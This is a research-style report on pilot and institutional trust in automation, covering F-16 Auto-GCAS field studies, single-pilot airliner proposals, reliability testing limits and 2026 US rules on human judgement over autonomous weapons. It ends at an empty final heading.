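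The designers therefore ranked their principles. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not impede the mission, and only then avoid collisions. To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, the engineers asked them to fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

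An automatic pull-up has to start late enough that pilots don't regard it as a nuisance, but early enough that the aircraft can still clear the ground. The "nuisance budget" is the time between those two points.

Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly for a fighter. At a constant 200 metres a second, a jet that doesn't need to roll first loses about 290 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up from a 45-degree dive, and about 910 metres from a vertical dive. An automatic pull-up at 300 metres would come too late for the vertical dive, but would repeatedly interrupt a pilot deliberately flying level at 150 metres. Timing the pull-up by how soon the aircraft will run out of room to recover avoids both problems.

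Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 minutes to an hour each. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They wanted its manoeuvre to be late but aggressive, using much of the aircraft's capability. It also helped that the manoeuvre, a wings-level 5 g pull-up, was the one they had been trained to fly.

They also valued a pair of chevrons on the display in front of the pilot. These move towards each other as the aircraft approaches a possible collision and meet when the system is about to act. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first, or at least won't be surprised. The fifteen test pilots were not typical users, because they had far more experience with the system than a squadron pilot would have at first.

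The developers treated false activations just as seriously when they adapted the system to the F-35. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* (2019) describes a low-level flight through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false collision warnings.

### Three years in the squadrons

F-16 squadrons began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in late 2014. From 2015 to 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed pilots who flew with it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's interviews, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years.

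| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. If so, most pilots in the third year trusted the system without ever having experienced one.

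In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and many were confused by it. Early errors made them uncertain, and technical explanations of what had caused each error helped. Some units flew with the system off, and some pilots switched it off for formation flights.

A cockpit video was the turning point for pilots' trust in the system. A student pilot had fainted during a training mission, and his F-16 was diving towards the ground when the system started to pull up. The student regained consciousness and pulled harder. By the third year, the video was "kind of legendary" among F-16 pilots, and the system had also saved an instructor.

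Pilots also became familiar with Auto-GCAS through training. A related function let them start an automatic recovery themselves, for example if they felt disoriented. Instructors told them to practice using it, so they learned what an automatic recovery felt like. Their course also came to include instruction on Auto-GCAS.

The study can't show how much each of these changes contributed, because they happened together and all the squadron pilots studied had access to the same system. The researchers also passed their findings to the engineers, who used them to improve the system. The number of survey responses fell by almost half over the three years, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less inclined to reply. A record of how often pilots switched it off each year would be a stronger test than their answers. Even so, the rise from "moderate at best" to "universal" is too large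 to dismiss as a change in who replied.

Pilots' trust rose even though the system was still imperfect. In the second year, they became concerned about a new kind of unwanted activation, and a fix was still pending a year later. Lyons's summary suggests that they tolerated the flaw because they understood the system, could predict it and could still direct it.

### Lives saved

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, whom the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) cited on 2 December. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older.

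Counting each of these cases as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That is easy to accept if the pilot was unconscious, but harder to establish if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up in time. The tally also leaves out any F-16s that hit the ground with the system on board, so it can't give a success rate by itself. But about one save a year, in a fleet of more than 600 equipped aircraft by 2016, is a substantial benefit for a system whose hardware was mostly already on the jets. The researcher whose work persuaded the Air Force to adopt it had estimated that every dollar spent would save $65 in replacement aircraft.

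Pilots have since become advocates of automatic ground collision avoidance. Pilots and safety campaigners "have long pushed" for it on the US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornet and EA-18G Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy wrote in a budget request that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy was about to start installing it. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s.

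### What operators say they want

Surveys about other kinds of automation are less favourable. In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

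Auto-GCAS acts under extreme time pressure, but its task could hardly be more critical, so a reader of the survey alone would not have predicted its success. Pilots probably made an exception because an unconscious pilot cannot give consent.

People who prefer to give consent before a machine acts can still fail to notice when they should refuse it. In Olson and Sarter (2001), *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents in which some of the machine's proposed actions conflicted with the pilots' goals. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead.

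Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed US ground controllers, the troops who direct air strikes from the battlefield. The controllers preferred crewed aircraft to drones, particularly when friendly troops were in danger. But the drones they knew had human pilots who flew them from far away, so their answers are better evidence of how they view a pilot's distance than of how they view machines making decisions. A controller may believe that a pilot overhead understands the fight better than a remote one, or cares more about the people below.

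In Paul Lushenko's surveys of US officers, trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on what the weapon was for and how much human oversight it had. Some officers also supported adopting weapons that they did not fully trust. Officers might do so, for example, if they expect an enemy to use such weapons first.

These surveys are good evidence of what operators would accept today, but weaker evidence of what they would accept after using a new system. F-16 pilots also objected to Auto-GCAS before they had experience with it.

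What people do in an emergency can differ from what they generally prefer. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air, a small twin-engined aircraft, suddenly lost cabin pressure over the western United States. Its Garmin Autoland system, which can land an aircraft without a pilot, engaged automatically. AIN (2026) reports that the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but chose to leave the system engaged until it landed the aircraft in Colorado. They described this as conservative judgement. One decision can't show how pilots in general would act.

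### AI pilots and drone wingmen

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to measure pilots' trust in an AI by tracking where they look instead of asking them. In early trials for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which DARPA described in 2021, a pilot sat in the back of a small training jet and managed a wider battle on a screen. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, so that the AI seemed to be flying the aircraft. Sensors recorded where the back-seat pilot's head and eyes were pointing. The more time the pilot spent looking outside to check on the aircraft instead of managing the battle, the less they seemed to trust the AI.

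This is a sensible measure of reliance, but a pilot who checks on an unproven AI may have the right amount of trust in it. To find out, researchers would have to vary how well the AI flies and see whether pilots check more often when it flies badly.

An AI later flew the X-62, a heavily modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. According to *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a blog post by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, the programme made more than 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026. The safety pilots on board never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes a later test in which the aircraft used infrared data to guide itself into position to intercept another jet.

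The unused switch is better evidence of the AI's performance than of the pilots' trust. A safety pilot's job is to intervene if the AI breaks the test's limits, so even a pilot who distrusts it won't use the switch if the AI stays within those limits. Test pilots on a planned flight also know far more about what the AI will attempt than a squadron pilot would in combat.

Air forces now want fighter pilots to direct uncrewed "wingmen", and the number of drones a pilot can handle depends partly on how closely the pilot has to watch each one. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that, in a study by Lyons and colleagues, fighter pilots working with several simulated drones did not lose trust in the reliable drones when another one was unreliable. This suggests that they judged each drone by its own performance.

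The unreliable drone did require more mental effort. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported a lower workload, but it's unclear which caused the other. Trust may reduce the urge to check, or a drone that demands constant attention may lose the pilot's trust. Lyons cautioned that this was a single study that others needed to repeat.

Evidence on real drone wingmen is still scarce. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examines how the accuracy of a computer's recommendations affects the trust of pilots controlling such aircraft. Scielzo and Lin call the effect of trust on pilots and missions a key research gap.

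### How trust rises and falls

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tracked how the trust of 51 participants changed as they supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. The robots moved in a ring, and each participant adjusted its width. A wider ring moved faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor. Participants could also earn points by solving subtraction problems, which gave them a reason not to watch the robots all the time.

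Before each session, participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire. During the session, they reported whenever their trust rose or fell, and each report counted as a change of 5 percentage points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused to prompt them.

Williams and colleagues then fitted a simple equation to the reports:

*next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c*

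Performance here is the robots' recent rate of finding survivors, minus a baseline from the session so far. The number *a* is the share of current trust that carries over to the next time step, so a lower *a* means trust changes faster. Many earlier models used the same values whether the machine did well or badly. This one uses separate values for each case, so it can represent people losing trust faster than they gain it, or the reverse.

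| Group | Share of participants | *a* in bad spells | *a* in good spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Optimistic | 8.1% | 0.996 | 0.971 |

In the pessimistic group, the old level of trust faded about four times as fast in bad spells as in good ones (1.2% per step versus 0.3%). In the optimistic group, it faded about seven times as fast in good spells as in bad ones. The saying that trust is quick to lose and slow to gain therefore fitted about a third of participants.

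The groups are tentative. Their percentages match a total of 49 people, which would put only four in the optimistic group. The fitted value of *b* for the pessimists is negative, which, taken literally, means that better performance lowered their trust. The equation may reflect something else about these people, such as a tendency to press the button less often as the session went on. Still, when Williams and colleagues tested the models on a second session, the group models had a lower maximum error than a single model for everyone.

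The participants got updates on the robots' performance every few seconds, but an F-16 pilot may go years without needing Auto-GCAS. Other pilots' experiences therefore count for much more, and a single video can change opinion across a force. If a similar share of pilots lose trust quickly, an air force that introduces a system before fixing its false alarms could lose about a third of its users early on. Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS despite its early errors, but its dramatic rescues helped.

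### When more trust is dangerous

A pilot who believes that Auto-GCAS will always work may fly lower or more aggressively. In their study of test pilots, Lyons and colleagues warned that the chevrons could encourage this because they show how close the aircraft is to the point where the system will act. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). The chevrons may have made strafing safer by warning pilots to pull up, but they may also have encouraged some pilots to dive closer to the ground.

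Bolder flying is unlikely to cancel out the system's benefit. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. If the system achieves that, 2% would still happen, so pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often before the number of crashes returned to its old level. But the 98% is based on accidents among pilots who had no such system, and new habits could create dangers that it handles less well.

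Overtrust is more harmful when the machine's errors are common or hard to notice, as they were with Patriot. The worst Auto-GCAS error would also be fatal, but the system acts for only a few seconds in narrow circumstances, and a conscious pilot can feel what it is doing.

Too little trust can be deadly as well. ASASI's presentation uses the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen to examine why crews are reluctant to use automation. A campaign to raise trust would help such crews but could harm others, so training should teach operators when the machine works and when it doesn't.

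Judging when to trust a machine is harder if it keeps learning, because its strengths and weaknesses change after the operator's training ends. The Defense Science Board (2016) suggested giving operators a history of the system's training and experience, comparable to a soldier's service record. It also wanted machines to indicate when they are operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Auto-GCAS has less need for these measures because it follows fixed rules and always performs the same basic manoeuvre.

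### What has raised acceptance

The evidence for several features comes from pilots who used Auto-GCAS in service. For others, it comes from people's stated preferences or their behavior in experiments.

| Feature | Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Few unwanted activations | Test pilots gave this as their main reason for trust, and squadron pilots also judged the system largely by its performance | Test flights and service |
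| Well-known rescues | Trust rose after pilots saw the video of the student's rescue | Service |
| A display that shows when the system will act | Pilots liked the chevrons from the first year | Test flights and service |
| Practice with automatic recoveries | Pilots became familiar with the manoeuvre by triggering it themselves | Service |
| Human approval of each action | Airline pilots prefer it | Survey |
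| A description of the system as well tested | West Point cadets took its advice nearly twice as often | Experiment |

Even the evidence from service is mostly pilots' own explanations. No air force has given some squadrons the chevrons and others a version without them, so a feature that pilots praise may have mattered less than they think. Rescues by Auto-GCAS are also hard to reproduce with other kinds of automation. A pilot saved by the system can tell the whole squadron about it, but there may be no such story when a drone correctly holds its fire.

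## Why do regulators and armed forces keep a person in charge?

Regulators and armed forces keep a person in charge for reasons of safety, law, jobs and public opinion. The machine may not have a long enough record to show that it is safe, and testing may not be able to provide one, because weather, failures and enemies vary more than any test programme can. Somebody must be legally accountable for a crash or a wrongful killing. Pilots and officers have an interest in keeping their jobs, and passengers and voters may object even to a machine with an excellent record.

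People often combine these reasons in one argument, but each has to be addressed differently. A good safety record can resolve doubts about safety, but courts would still need a way to decide whom to hold responsible. A new liability law could provide one, though nervous passengers might still refuse to board.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

Around 1950, a long-haul airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The radio operator was no longer needed once clear voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves. Inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position by measuring its acceleration, replaced the navigator. Automatic monitoring of engines, fuel and electrical systems then left the flight engineer with little to do.

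Removing the flight engineer caused the longest fight. From 1948, US rules required one on four-engined airliners above a certain weight. In 1965 the regulator replaced the weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer has to show that the proposed crew can handle six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the aircraft's systems and making command decisions. Pilots' unions still wanted a third person on the new jets, and some airlines flew the small Boeing 737 with three. By 1981 two-person jets had been in service for about 15 years, so a presidential task force could examine their record. It concluded that safety did not require a third crew member.

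Going from two pilots to one differs from removing the navigator and the engineer, whose separate jobs were taken over by machines. The second pilot can do the same job as the first, and so serves as a check and a backup. US airline rules also require at least two pilots, so a manufacturer that showed in the workload test that one pilot could cope would still need a change in the law.

### What NASA's simulator study found

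Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, compared flights with both pilots at the controls, with one free to rest during the cruise, and with one pilot flying alone. NASA ran the experiment with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Over two days, eighteen airline crews flew a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator. Some flights were normal, and others involved failures, including unreliable airspeed readings and a loss of hydraulic pressure.

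Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than crews of two, and they rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. Even so, both lone pilots and crews of two overcame the failure in every case.

Supporters and opponents of smaller crews can both use these results. The experiment used a present-day Boeing cockpit designed for two people, so the extra workload may overstate what a lone pilot would face in a cockpit designed for one. The successful recoveries are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that a large increase in risk could easily produce no crash among 18 crews. Workload is a more sensitive measure in a small experiment, and its increase was clear evidence against flying alone with current equipment.

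### Why Europe's regulator held back

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two proposals. In "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots are on board, but during the cruise one rests while the other stays at the controls. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot is on board for the whole flight. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, and EASA published the results in 2025.

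The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot at the controls in cruise would be as safe as two. They named several hazards:

- The pilot at the controls may become ill or fall asleep, with nobody there to notice.
- The resting pilot may need time to become fully alert after waking, a problem known as sleep inertia.
- Nobody cross-checks what the pilot at the controls enters or decides.
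- Even a trip to the toilet leaves the controls unattended.

A resting pilot may have very little time to help. The captain of Air France 447 was resting when the autopilot disconnected, less than five minutes before the crash. Two co-pilots were at the controls, so a second person does not guarantee safety. But a lone pilot would have had nobody to question the decision to raise the nose.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in *Pilot incapacitation occurrences 2010–2014* that a pilot became incapacitated on about one in every 34,000 flights by large airliners, most often because of a stomach illness. At that rate, there would be about 1,000 cases a year across 35 million flights worldwide. A second pilot can land the aircraft, but with only one on board, a machine or somebody on the ground would have to take over in each serious case. The risk is somewhere in between when one pilot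 flies the cruise while the other rests, because the resting pilot can take over if woken in time.

EASA rejected smaller crews, but not permanently. In its 2025 safety plan, the agency turned to "smart cockpits", equipment that could, for example, detect that a pilot is unwell or help with a difficult failure. It first wants to find out whether this equipment makes flying with two pilots safer. Starting with two pilots makes sense because the second pilot can catch the equipment's mistakes while it builds up a track record.

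### What the two sides want

Airlines would save most on long flights. US rules let two pilots fly for eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. A longer flight needs a third pilot, and one longer than 13 hours needs a fourth. If one pilot could rest while the other flew, two might be enough for many of these flights. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus to fly the A350 this way, possibly from 2025. Manufacturers also argue that the cruise is the quietest part of a flight, and that better automation could reduce crew errors.

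Pilots' unions argue that two alert pilots are the most important safety feature of an airliner. They also point to deliberate acts. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Single-pilot cruising would leave one pilot alone at the controls for hours on a normal flight. The unions also have political influence. In 2018 Congress dropped a proposal for research on single-pilot cargo aircraft from a US aviation bill after the unions campaigned against it.

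Pilots' unions and airlines both have money at stake. A union would probably oppose a smaller crew even if it were safe, and an airline would save the same salaries even if the smaller crew were slightly less safe. These motives don't make either side's argument wrong. The record did not support the unions' position on the flight engineer, but EASA's researchers found most of the hazards the unions name now.

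Passengers are cautious as well. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they would take one. A flight with one pilot is a smaller change, and people may become more willing to take such flights as they get used to them, just as F-16 pilots came to accept automatic ground collision avoidance. But airlines would still have to sell tickets in the first year, before passengers are used to the change.

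### Why testing cannot settle the question alone

Testers struggle to prove that a system almost never fails. If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* hours is *e* to the power of −*rn*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *r*, testers need that chance to be 5% or less, so *rn* must be at least about 3. They therefore need to run the system without a failure for about three times the average time between failures that they want to prove.

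Aviation regulators want an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Proving this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 750 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year. Simulator tests are limited in the same way. If crews handled 300 simulated failures without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as one in 100 failures.

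Engineers avoid this problem by testing the parts and calculating how often the whole system will fail. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation only works if the failures are independent, so it doesn't cover a mistake in a program that all three run, or a situation the designers never considered. Regulators can keep a pilot for those cases, although pilots may also struggle to work out what the automation is doing.

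Weapons meet more varied conditions than airliners, and the enemy tries to change them. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether civilians are near, give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Testers can sample these combinations, but an opponent who learns which ones confuse the weapon will seek them out, so earlier test results may be a poor guide to how it performs in combat. Nobody has tested human judgement across a billion combinations either, but commanders have long experience of how people fail, and can discipline or retrain them.

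### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy allows autonomous weapons to fire without a person approving every shot, though many people assume otherwise. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase does not mean manual control. A person can assess the area, decide to send the weapon there and let it choose its targets.

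An officer who switches a ship's gun to automatic mode during a missile attack can comply even if nobody could stop a particular shot in time.

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three of them, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman and two others must approve it again before forces use it. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, such as Phalanx, are exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need.

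The flexible wording is useful because the right amount of control differs between a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that hunts for vehicles. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. A lenient review board and a strict one could both say they had followed the policy.

Congress has tried to find out how the Pentagon applies its autonomous weapons policy. The 2023 revision was the first change to the policy's wording since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023). Lawmakers then required the Pentagon to brief them within 30 days of any further change. A year later they added annual reports, due until the end of 2029. These must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted by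 waiver, and those still under review, according to DefenseScoop's description of the bill (2024). The defence act for 2026 also requires an unclassified notice of each waiver, giving its reason and expected length.

These lists could show whether the review ever stops anything. If a board refuses nothing, the review may be a formality, or developers may be withdrawing weak proposals before the board meets. Lawmakers would need to know about the withdrawn proposals to tell the difference.

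### The rules that senators wrote in June 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders pushed to loosen controls on AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

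The Senate Armed Services Committee responded the same month in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9. The draft would turn the "appropriate levels of human judgment" policy into law and make it more specific. According to Liang, an autonomous weapon would have to:

- let human operators supervise it, intervene and end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
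- give its controllers enough data to monitor it
- keep records of how and why it selected targets.

The draft would also ban using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident lists leave out near misses, so the database would help fill that gap if crews report them honestly.

The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also wanted a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it more firmly (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous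 Warfare Command*).

The rules on human judgement, which Senator Mark Kelly championed, require that people can supervise and intervene, but not that they approve each shot. Only in a broad sense, then, would they block the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write they would. The rules could still permit a weapon that acts faster than its supervisor can react, if officials accept a stop button as a means of intervention. A drone that has lost its radio link is a harder case, because nobody can supervise it. A strict reading would rule out autonomous attacks in areas with heavy jamming, which are among the places where armed forces most want them.

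Other lawmakers proposed stricter or broader rules. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a second source for each target. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), focuses on who is accountable.

| Rule or proposal | What people must do | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgement, for example by deciding where to deploy the weapon | Weapons with autonomous functions, with exemptions from senior review |
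| Senate committee's draft | Be able to supervise, intervene and stop the weapon | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act | Oversee or approve any intentionally lethal use and, for five years, check each target against data that does not come only from AI | Exempts missile defence |
| HALO Act | Serve as the accountable individuals for each system | Also covers AI that only recommends or ranks targets |

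The second-source requirement is meant for reviewers who see only the machine's data. It might not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, because the outdated record came from a database built by people and could have counted as the second source.

The scope of the rules matters as much as their strictness. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, while software such as Maven helps people choose targets for weapons that people then launch. The House committee's version of the defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". On most other points the House version was less detailed than the Senate's and left more decisions to the Pentagon.

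Negotiators from the two chambers released a combined text on 8 December. The announcement by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) names the bills that were merged but does not mention which rules on autonomous weapons were kept. The opening parts of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) include provisions on buying, developing and testing machines, such as operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and a plan for drone-based reconnaissance units. The Senate committee's rules on human judgement are not in these parts, but they may appear later in the combined text, because the committee's own bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), placed them much later, among the provisions on AI. Whether negotiators kept them is unconfirmed.

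### Accountability does not always add safety

Many of these proposals are at least partly about blame. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to a fear that autonomous systems could kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (ARI, 2026), from an advocacy group, urged Congress to give service members the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. Airline law similarly makes the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over it.

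A named person who expects to answer for a decision may check it more carefully. But the law can also make someone responsible who lacks the time, information or training to exercise that responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 fits this description fairly well, since his training and the system's design had made his mistake likely.

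Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also assigning responsibility for earlier decisions, such as approving a weapon's test results, writing the rules it follows and choosing how many people review its targets. The people who make those decisions usually have weeks to think, while an operator may have eight seconds.

Public opinion also favours keeping a person in charge, though less firmly than campaigners suggest. In a 2021 Ipsos survey of 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became more favourable if the weapons would protect US troops or if other countries were developing them. Answers to a general question about such weapons therefore poorly predict how people would react in a war.

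### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove contract terms that barred their use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

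The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the ban on safety grounds, arguing that the best models of the time were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. By that reasoning, the ban should end when a model has a good enough record. The Pentagon objected because it did not want a private supplier to decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

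Anthropic's terms were stricter than government policy, because Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit them. A supplier knows a lot about how its model fails, which helps in judging whether a weapon should rely on it. But the supplier knows much less about the military situation, and voters can't remove its executives. The stronger argument for the company's limits is that nobody else was enforcing a specific standard of reliability, though clear laws would weaken that argument.

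The two sides also had to rely on the term "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what it means. Adding "fully" doesn't help much, as the ten levels of automation illustrate. Meanwhile, Claude was already helping with human-supervised military work, including on the first day of the war with Iran.

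### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. That forum works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and by the start of 2026 it had produced no binding treaty. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but its resolutions are not binding. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026. The convention's expert group had until a review conference in November 2026 to complete its proposals. Its drafts would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

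Many governments that favour a treaty speak of "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "human judgment". The difference is partly practical, because a commander who sends out a weapon that picks its own targets has exercised judgment, but some governments would deny that the commander still controls it.

### Does resistance follow the evidence?

Institutions keep people in charge partly because they doubt a machine's safety, and they sometimes give way as its record improves. Britain's introduction of automatic landing is an example. In the 1960s, the regulator required that automatic landing cause no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings. Proving this directly would have taken some 30 million landings, so engineers instead measured where and how hard aircraft touched down, and calculated how often the Trident airliner's triplicated autopilot would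 fail.

A Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in 1965, in conditions where the pilots could see the runway and take over. Permission to land in thick fog, where pilots could do much less to check the system, came in stages over the following years. This let the airline gain experience in good weather, where a failure was least dangerous, before relying on the system in bad weather.

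Collision avoidance developed in a similar way after a disaster. Most airliners carry a device that warns of an approaching aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the device told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo jet whose crew had followed its own device. All 71 people aboard died. International rules later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the device. In 2009 EASA certified an Airbus function that lets the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre while the pilots watch. The regulator accepted this move from human execution to human oversight because it had strong evidence that human discretion could cause fatal accidents.

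Other institutions have held back functions that worked. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance took more than 30 years to go from early development to squadron use. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the armed forces were not fully using the automatic take-off, landing and route planning they already had. In 2013 the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone, landed by itself on an aircraft carrier, one of a naval pilot's hardest tasks. The Navy later chose to develop a drone tanker instead of a strike aircraft. Critics blamed a culture of resistance to competition among pilots, but a strike drone would also have cost more and faced much better air defences. The landings had shown that the drone could return to a ship, a small part of a strike aircraft's job.

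Armed forces can also give machines more freedom than the evidence supports. Before 2003, Patriot's combat record in automatic mode came from shooting at ballistic missiles, which is a different task from operating among friendly aircraft. In 2026, the Senate committee wanted the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The cut would leave both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons with less evidence.

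These cases suggest that institutions respond to evidence most readily when the automated function is narrow, failures are easy to count and people can still monitor the system during its first years. Landing and collision avoidance meet these conditions, but choosing human targets meets almost none of them, so armed forces have a reason for caution there that is unrelated to prejudice against machines.

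### What delay costs

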